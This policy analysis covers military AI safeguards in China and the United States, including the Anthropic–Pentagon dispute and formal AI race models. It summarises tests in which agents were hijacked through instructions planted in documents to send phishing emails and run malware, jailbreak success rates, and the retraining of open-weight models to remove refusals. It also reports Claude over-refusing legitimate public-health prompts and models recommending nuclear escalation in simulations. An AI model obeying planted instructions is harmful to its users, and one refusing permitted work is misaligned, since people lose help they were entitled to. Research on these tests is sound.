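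Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognise that integrating AI will be difficult and may create weaknesses an enemy could exploit. This suggests that the concerns of 2020–22 persist. None of these studies can establish how far AI has spread through the PLA. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that outsiders cannot measure this accurately.

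### Party control as a brake

PLA units have political commissars and Party committees that share authority with commanders. This might work as a safeguard, because a leadership that does not let a colonel act without approval has little reason to let a drone do so. Bresnick argues in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit its use of decision-support software, though he presents this as a handicap.

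The same distrust of officers can make machines more attractive. According to the *Wish List*, the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Such software can also help headquarters run distant units directly. A commander in Beijing who wanted to direct those 80 aircraft himself couldn't follow 80 video feeds, so he would need software to select what he sees and propose what each aircraft should do next. The Party would keep control of the decision to attack, but a program would take over most of the pilots' judgment about what is below them.

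Party control is therefore most likely to limit weapons that choose targets without human supervision. It probably does much less to limit software that advises the people in charge. It is also a safeguard against disobedience, but a drone that operates as the Party intends can still make errors, such as misidentifying a ferry.

Jamming complicates this further. The *Roadblocks* study cites several writers who described the radio links between drones and operators as slow, fragile or easy to disrupt. Some wanted better networks, while others wanted more autonomy so that a drone could carry on without its link. If communications fail in a war, a military that insists on central control has to either let its drones act without it or lose the use of them. Public documents don't show which the PLA would choose.

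### Whether the PLA is cautious because it distrusts AI

The more reassuring reading is that Chinese commanders know AI is unreliable and are adopting it slowly. Many of the Chinese authors whose work *Roadblocks* reviews were wary of using systems that people can't explain, predict or control. They feared that such systems could start or escalate wars, kill civilians or attack friendly troops. They also argued that soldiers will not use a system they do not trust. Most of those who discussed the technology's shortcomings doubted that anyone could yet use it responsibly and effectively.

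These concerns are probably sincere, because the specialists who raised them were writing in Chinese for their peers and had little reason to reassure foreigners. American officials express similar concerns about whether AI can be trusted, and if theirs count as a sign of responsibility, the Chinese concerns should too.

But Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence what the PLA fields. The same writing is also full of enthusiasm for AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States. Writers who hold both views typically conclude that China should fix the technology quickly rather than wait.

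Slow adoption would be better evidence of caution if anyone could observe it. Even then, it might have other causes, such as a shortage of advanced chips or skilled staff, both of which Bresnick mentions.

### Whether the PLA's tests are reliable

The more worrying interpretation is that the PLA is under pressure to modernise, nobody outside it can check its work, and corrupt officials approve faulty equipment.

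The PLA is under pressure to modernise. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that Xi wants it to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and to become a world-class force by the middle of the century. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, finds that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut that can make up for missing combat experience. A commander whose staff lack the experience to manage without the software is badly placed to judge whether it works. However, deadlines don't prove that anyone skips tests, and the Pentagon has them too, with more since 2025.

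There is also good evidence of corruption in the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons. Li Shangfu took over the department in 2017 and later became defence minister. In July 2023 the department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017, about when he took over. China removed him as minister in October 2023, and the Party expelled him in June 2024 over bribery. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, who ran the department before Li. The ministry gave few details, and cases at this level can be about political loyalty as well as money.

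China replaced the commander and political commissar of its Rocket Force, which operates its land-based missiles, in the summer of 2023. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that US intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, and silo lids that didn't open properly. If that is true, somebody accepted equipment with faults that a simple inspection should have found. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, their evidence is not public, and neither fault involves AI.

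Asia Society's *PLA Watch #2* (2025) reported that scrutiny of the defence sector intensified in early 2025 and that PLA media gave more coverage to Rocket Force exercises with unpredictable conditions and simulated enemy disruption. Such exercises can expose equipment that doesn't work despite officially passing its trials, so the purges may have led to better checks. However, PLA media have a strong incentive to present the force as recovering.

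In a rough calculation, bribery could nearly double the share of approved systems that have a serious fault, although most would still be sound. Suppose one prototype in five has a serious fault, and honest testers catch 80 per cent of the faulty ones and pass all the sound ones. About 5 per cent of the systems that pass will then be faulty. If suppliers of a quarter of the faulty systems can buy a pass, the share rises to about 9 per cent.

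No public case shows that anyone bribed a tester of an AI system. Officials can take bribes for choosing a supplier, inflating a price or arranging a promotion even if nobody rigs the tests. A new commercial supplier might have fewer ties to old networks of favours, but corruption might also be easier if few officers can judge its software.

A purge also shows that the state caught a failure and announced it. It would be unfair to count every disgraced general against Chinese safeguards while assuming that a country with no such cases has no such failures. Still, the first two heads of the department that manages weapons development were both purged, so the problem probably went beyond a few junior buyers.

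The two readings are compatible and may be connected. Commanders who suspect that a certificate is worthless have good reason to leave the system switched off. Their caution would then result from poor testing, and it would protect civilians only as long as the commanders were free to refuse to use the system. In a crisis, with orders to use everything available, the PLA could rely on systems that its officers had avoided in peacetime. If the tests are good, commanders should come to trust AI more as results accumulate.

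The available evidence doesn't strongly favour either reading. It is also less varied than it looks, because Bresnick wrote *Roadblocks*, co-wrote the *Wish List*, and is one of the two analysts in the Euronews report. His work is careful and unusually open about its limits, but these sources agree partly because they all draw on his views.

### Documents, inference and silence

China publishes almost nothing about how it tests military AI, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it has no such tests. The evidence for other common claims about Chinese safeguards also varies considerably.

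| Claim | What it rests on |
| --- | --- |
| The PLA has formal rules for testing and accepting weapons | Official notices and a published military standard |
| Chinese specialists doubt the reliability of AI and of their own test methods | Journal articles, mostly from 2020–22 |
| Corruption has reached the top of weapons procurement | Official announcements |
| The PLA experiments quickly with AI | Procurement requests from 2023–24 |
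| The PLA fields AI without enough testing | Inference from deadlines, short contracts and corruption elsewhere |
| Party control keeps decisions away from machines | Inference from how the PLA is organised |
| The PLA has no internal counterpart to Directive 3000.09 | Silence |
| The PLA does not review AI weapons for legality | Silence, despite a treaty duty to do so |

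## Commercial AI models in military use

When a military uses a commercial language model, some of the safeguards depend on a company outside the chain of command. The company has already trained the model to refuse some requests, and often rules out others by contract. In the United States, a 2026 court dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made much of this arrangement public. Chinese developers and the PLA have had no comparable public dispute.

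### What a supplier can control

A supplier can train a model to refuse certain tasks, monitor what users do with it, set terms of use, and withdraw access from customers who break them. How well these limits work depends largely on where the model runs.

The table compares ordinary Claude, Claude Gov and open-weight models. Ordinary Claude runs under Anthropic's supervision, while Claude Gov, a version for national security users, runs on government or contractors' systems. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Most of the details about Claude come from the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

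| Safeguard | Ordinary Claude | Claude Gov | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, tailored to government work | Yes, but users can train them away |
| Monitoring | Anthropic can detect harmful use and sometimes intervene | Software scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores | The developer sees nothing |
| Terms of use | Full usage policy | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can't enforce technically | A licence, which the developer can't enforce technically |
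| Withdrawal | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model, but could decline to supply the next one | Impossible |

A user who has a model's weights can copy them to a computer with no internet connection and run the model for years. The developer cannot monitor the user's prompts or cut off access by closing an account. The user can also retrain the model on examples of the answers it used to refuse, which costs far less than training a new model.

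Models trained to refuse harmful requests can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal in an air-defence centre could lead to deaths.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

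US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing military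 operations.

Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. Tests showing that the model is good enough should resolve an objection about reliability, but they might not resolve one of principle, so the Pentagon had some grounds to doubt that better test results would end the dispute.

In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and might also invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that invoking the Act implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the supply chain designation implied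 that Anthropic endangered it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

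### The case for each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the commanders under them should decide how the military fights, within the law. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also accused the company of wanting a role in approving operational decisions. By his account, its leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to either of the two limits. If that account is accurate, the objection is serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

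Lin's order contradicted Michael's claim about disabling Claude. According to the order, it was undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers reduce this risk by testing each new model before approving it, although tests can miss deliberately hidden behaviour. That limitation applies to models from any supplier, and the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

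Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, still thinks the court underestimated the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier staying in a critical military system while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then can't be sure what the system will do.

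Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The legal question was therefore whether the government could also impose wider penalties. The more important question for military safeguards is whether the law alone limits use enough. "All lawful uses" can include autonomous weapons, since Directive 3000.09 permits them with senior approval, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. A contract adds a limit that the Pentagon can't change on its own, but that limit covers only one company's models and reflects the judgment of unelected executives.

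### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict".

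On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she held that openly negotiating over terms of use does not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process.

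On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

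The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could switch Claude off. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". He also cited tasks that Claude had refused and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin had given that dispute little weight because Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

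One designation fell and the other survived because they rested on different statutes, but the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its advocacy, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the company published calls for AI limits. Lin pointed to Michael's memorandum, in which he counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. Both courts may be partly right. The rejected term is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using it in work unrelated to the military.

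Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted to stop hostile or deceptive interference, not safety restrictions that an American company builds in openly. The National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could also cover ordinary commercial features, such as a supplier's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The ruling gives suppliers a reason to leave refusals out of models they sell to the military, or at least to get the Pentagon's agreement to each one. This could weaken a technical limit that works even when a user ignores the contract, but it could also reduce surprises for troops, who would know in advance what the model won't do.

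For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but this ruling does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

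### The supplier clause in NSPM-11

While both cases were under way, the White House addressed the Pentagon's fear of a remote shutdown in NSPM-11. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American troops depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) quotes stricter wording, under which agencies must use contracts to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary "possesses the capability" to do these things or to prevent the system's use.

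Based on the facts in Lin's order, Claude Gov already came close to meeting this standard, because Anthropic could not access a model once it was deployed. The clause should matter more for models that run on their supplier's servers, because the supplier can end a customer's access within minutes.

The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* calls the clause the memorandum's most striking provision, since a company could no longer decide on its own to pull a model over safety concerns. That is a drawback if the company finds a dangerous fault and officials are slow to respond. But the clause also has a good safety rationale, because a hacker who broke into a supplier could use the same power to shut the model off.

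The clause doesn't seem to ban terms of use or force a company to sell its next model. It is less clear whether training a model to refuse some tasks would violate it, since an official could argue that refusing a lawful task prevents the model's use.

### What other American suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

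OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement reflected the principles of no domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These resemble Anthropic's limits, but the second is weaker because a human can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Directive 3000.09 already requires such responsibility. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost a customer to OpenAI. The agreement's effect depends on its exact wording. A clause that only repeats current law adds almost nothing, while one that keeps today's rules in force for the life of the contract would still protect people if the Pentagon later relaxed those rules.

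The Next Web reported that by June the Pentagon had also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. These companies probably accepted the standard clause, since Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon can choose from several suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them, and a single company's refusal is a weaker safeguard. If one supplier refuses a use that the others accept, the use can still go ahead.

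### Open-weight models in the PLA

The best-known Chinese example involves an American model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it could not revoke the researchers' access to the model.

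Since then the PLA's interest seems to have moved to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported seeing about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support missions by itself. The Xi'an Technological University researchers mentioned earlier claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

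The tenders show only what units wanted to buy, Norinco was advertising a product, and the Xi'an researchers were reporting on their own system. Producing 10,000 assessments quickly also does little to show that they are good. Together, these reports make it very likely that the PLA is experimenting with open-weight models, but they do not establish how far it relies on them in operations.

No Chinese company seems to have publicly refused to let the PLA use a language model. DeepSeek came closest by prohibiting military use in the licence for some of its earlier models. But it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence with no such ban. There is no public sign that DeepSeek tried to enforce the earlier ban, and it would have had no technical means to do so.

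Chinese companies can publicly object to military uses in general, as two hardware makers did in 2022. In April the drone maker DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it wanted to keep its drones out of combat. In October the robot maker Unitree and five other companies promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Neither DJI nor Unitree was refusing a request from the PLA.

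Publicly refusing the PLA would be far riskier. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company that defied the military couldn't count on a court to protect it as Lin protected Anthropic. The absence of refusals is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers have no objections, and better evidence that they can't act as a public check. Even a developer willing to refuse couldn't withhold models the PLA has already downloaded.

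An open-weight model also gives the PLA a system that no supplier can switch off, which is what NSPM-11 seeks for American forces. Both militaries are moving towards similar independence from their suppliers. The American military is doing this mostly through contracts, while the PLA can download open-weight models.

### Hijacking and jailbreak tests

If suppliers have less control after delivery, a model's own behaviour matters more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the most detailed official comparison in September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models and four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

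One set of tests examined whether attackers could hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as email) by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model in the evaluation, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

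CAISI also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's trained refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

These differences are large and unlikely to be due to chance. But CAISI is part of a government that competes with China in AI and a department that promotes American technology, so a replication by a neutral laboratory would be valuable. The models are also more than a year old.

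The hijacking result is more relevant to a military than the jailbreak result. Intelligence software has to read enemy material, such as captured files and intercepted messages, and the enemy can plant instructions in it. Jailbreak resistance mostly protects the public from malicious users. An officer who asks a military model to plan an attack is doing his job, so both militaries would probably remove refusals that interfere with that work.

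### Escalation in simulated crises

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), working with the American AI company Scale AI, has tested how AI models advise governments in a crisis. The researchers gave models foreign-policy scenarios with a choice of responses and counted how often each model selected an escalatory one. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, summarises the results.

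| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Conventional crises, 66,473 data points | Qwen2 escalated almost 45 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both American, were about the same, followed by DeepSeek |
| Nuclear use, seven American and Chinese models | DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 per cent of the time |
| Nuclear threats, same seven models | DeepSeek and Qwen chose to threaten nuclear use about 20 per cent of the time, more than any other model |
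| Acquiring nuclear weapons, same seven models | DeepSeek and Qwen recommended it most often, by a statistically significant margin |

Jensen and Atalan conclude that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, have worrying escalatory tendencies. The nuclear results support this fairly well, but the conventional results don't, because two American models escalated about as often as Qwen2 and more often than DeepSeek. In the conventional test, escalation varied at least as much among American models as between American and Chinese ones.

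The percentages are also hard to interpret on their own. If a scenario has two options and one is escalatory, a model that chooses at random will escalate half the time. Escalation is not always a mistake either, since a government that never responds to an attack may invite another. Comparing the models with experienced officials who faced the same scenarios would help show which models are reckless.

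Some models were also more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising Russia or China. If that bias persisted in military versions, the same model could be more dangerous when used by the United States than by China.

The models in the conventional test are several generations old. The nuclear study is newer, but the researchers had only submitted it to a conference when Jensen and Atalan wrote about it, so it may not have gone through peer review yet.

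### Why weaker models don't prove weaker military safeguards

CAISI and CSIS tested civilian models, and a military can change a model before using it, restrict what it reads, and have people check its output. The number of successful hijackings is roughly

successful hijackings = planted instructions that reach the model × share the model follows × share that staff fail to catch.

A military whose model follows only 1 per cent of planted instructions would still suffer about five successful hijackings a year if it connected the model to so many sources that 1,000 such instructions reached it, and its overworked staff missed half of the results. A military whose model follows 12 per cent would suffer about one a year if it kept the model on an isolated network where only 50 planted instructions reached it, and its staff missed a fifth of the results.

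The numbers could equally favour the military with the better model. Nobody outside the PLA knows which of its units use DeepSeek, how they have modified it or who checks its answers. The Pentagon discloses more about its suppliers, but it doesn't publish comparable test results for the versions its troops use.

Both militaries can also start from the same model. In November 2024, the same month Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Any difference in safety between an American and a Chinese system built on the same version of Llama would have to come from what each military did with it.

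## How a perceived gap could speed up deployment

A government could believe that its rival is careless with military AI and change nothing in response. The belief speeds up deployment only if officials draw a conclusion from it about their own safeguards. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rival applies fewer safeguards than we do.
2. Fewer safeguards let the rival field its systems sooner.
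3. Fielding sooner gives a real military advantage.
4. Our own safeguards cost time that we cannot recover.
5. So we should relax our safeguards.

"We" can be Washington or Beijing. A perceived gap is enough to start the argument, even if there is no actual one.

### Whether the rival is less careful, and faster for it

Public documents can't establish whether the PLA tests its AI less than the Pentagon does, yet even sceptics of the AI arms race tend to accept that it does. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) calls it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China are less concerned about ethics, safety and international law than the United States. He may be right, but he offers little evidence in the paper, and a state that cares little about ethics can still test its missiles thoroughly.

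Defenders of the argument can reply that governments have to act on probabilities. This is reasonable, since a defence minister will never have proof of what happens at the PLA's test ranges. But the argument then depends on how careless the rival probably is, and on how careless it would have to be to justify a change.

Carelessness doesn't necessarily speed up deployment. The F-35 fighter jet went into production before its first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top acquisition official later called "acquisition malpractice". According to Scharre, the programme still took 25 years from initial concept to first operational deployment. Early checks can even save time, because developers can fix errors most cheaply at the start of a project, as CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) points out.

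However, a small drone or a software update is much simpler than a fighter jet. If only three months of trials remain, skipping them gets the finished product to the troops three months earlier. The claim that fewer safeguards speed up deployment is therefore most plausible for cheap systems in the last stage before fielding.

### Whether fielding sooner is an advantage

An untested system may fail when troops need it. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned that it is risky to rush systems into the field to beat China, because some won't work as intended and the enemy will try to counter them, according to *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

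Scharre's account of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, shows that skipping tests can be deadly even in peacetime. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow around the rotors. That airflow later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 American troops.

This objection also implies that the fewer safeguards a rival applies, the less its head start should be worth, because its systems should fail more often. Officials who describe the rival as reckless and its AI as formidable therefore need to explain why having fewer safeguards doesn't make the AI less effective.

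There is a good case for fielding expendable weapons early, even if some of them fail, at least where few civilians are nearby. A hundred cheap drones of which sixty work may be more useful than twenty perfect ones that arrive a year later, and the troops who get them early can practise with them and report faults. This reasoning does not justify fielding an unreliable system that a president would use to judge whether missiles are on the way.

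### Whether safeguards cost time that nobody can recover

Testing delays delivery, but it can shorten the time between delivery and use, because commanders tend to avoid systems they don't trust. Suppose testers spend 12 months on a targeting tool and units adopt it 3 months later. A second tool gets only 4 months of testing, and commanders distrust it enough to leave it switched off for another 18. The first is in use after 15 months and the second after 22.

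These numbers are invented, but specialists expect the effect to be real. CNAS warns that the unfamiliar tactics an AI system learns can hold back its adoption if developers neglect the concerns of testers and operators. In 2023 the US National Academies concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without significantly better testing. Both were arguing for better testing, so a comparison of how quickly units adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems would be stronger evidence.

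Troops under fire may also adopt a tool within days if it seems to work, whether or not anyone has tested it. In that case, testing wouldn't speed up adoption, but it could keep troops from trusting the tool too much.

Whether lost time matters depends on when a war starts. If the chance of war were 2 per cent a year, a six-month delay would carry about a 1 per cent chance that war began before troops had the system. That risk might still be worth avoiding, given how destructive a war between the United States and China would be. But a government could recover some of the lost time without removing any safeguard, by hiring more testers or running trials in parallel.

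### Whether relaxing safeguards is the right response

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because relaxing safeguards also harms the state that does it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to justify lower safety thresholds for military AI, and that this makes the United States less secure.

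Supporters of speed can fairly reply that some safeguards aren't worth the delay, and that a rival's progress makes each month of delay riskier. But to justify dropping a particular test, they would have to show how long it takes and what it prevents, and a rival's carelessness isn't evidence of either.

A rival's carelessness matters directly to a state if the rival's accidents can harm it. A faulty warning system in either China or the United States could start a war that kills people in the other country. On this version of the argument, a state should hurry to deploy because it would be dangerous for a careless rival to deploy first. This version is better, and it is closer to the formal models of technology races.

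### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Scharre thinks this describes competition in military AI better than "arms race", a term scholars usually reserve for abnormally fast growth in military spending or forces.

A perceived gap could speed up deployment in both countries even if neither government wants a war. Suppose the United States shortens its approval process for drone swarms because it fears that China has no such process. China sees more American swarms near its coast and approves its own swarms faster. American officials then take this as confirmation of their fear.

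The political scientist Charles Glaser points out that making a rival less secure can deter aggression, and that competing is sometimes rational even if the rival will respond. Competition is harmful when the response leaves both states no safer than before, or worse off. For instance, both could end up with AI that fails more often, without either gaining a lead.

Safeguards make the dilemma worse because they are harder to see than weapons. China can photograph a new drone swarm, but it can't easily tell whether the Pentagon fielded the swarm quickly by skipping trials or by cutting paperwork. China may assume the Pentagon skipped trials and then skip its own.

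### A model in which the most capable team can't afford to be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

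In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 2.

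| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, as one would expect, but knowledge of the teams' capabilities surprisingly makes it more dangerous. When both capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the other team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The race is safer when each team knows only its own capability, because the teams that take large risks are then the weak ones, which rarely win.

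The model assumes that fewer safeguards increase speed, so it can't be used to show that they do. It also assumes that even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which is hard to believe for most military technology.

### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption of guaranteed victory. In their model of two states, a state's performance *k* is still its capability minus its safety, but state 1 wins with probability

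P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If two equally capable states start with the same safety level and one lowers its own by 0.2, that state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when *m* is 1, but to 88 per cent when *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because lowering safety improves a state's chance of winning by more.

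When decisiveness (*m*) is high, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy, as it can be in the earlier model. When *m* is lower, public knowledge is safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In the paper's main numerical example, the switch happens at about *m* = 6.

In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality both militaries would field their systems. In an extension where the loser's precautions matter too, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states invest less in safety, since each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

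They also consider a democracy racing against an autocracy. They assume that democracies tend to mind disasters more than autocracies do, and conclude that a democracy will choose less safety against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. This comes closest to a formal version of the argument about a careless rival. But the model assumes the autocracy is careless, so the result is not evidence about how China behaves.

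They expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners in a race to build a weapon such as a new fighter jet or tank, because losing would do them little harm. Many military uses of AI are probably more like a new jet or tank than the first atomic bomb.

### Why a rival that is behind may take more risks

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states to deploy a technology. The states gradually learn about it, moving through three levels of knowledge at a pace that depends on chance. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the top level can deploy safely. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

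In this model, a close race can be safer than an uneven one. If enmity is high and the cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the trailing state deploys early because waiting probably means losing. If that state catches up, it can instead get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is hopelessly behind, or only moderately hostile, holds back. The leader also sometimes deploys early, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

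Many of the Chinese specialists whose articles CSET reviewed thought the PLA was behind, so the model gives a reason to worry about Chinese haste without assuming that China is careless by nature. It also suggests that a growing American lead could temporarily increase the risk. But the modelers caution against using their results as a reason to help a rival catch up, and think that reducing enmity might work better. *The IAEA Solution*, a related draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), suggests that a leader could share some discoveries if the laggard promises not to pursue a particular technology.

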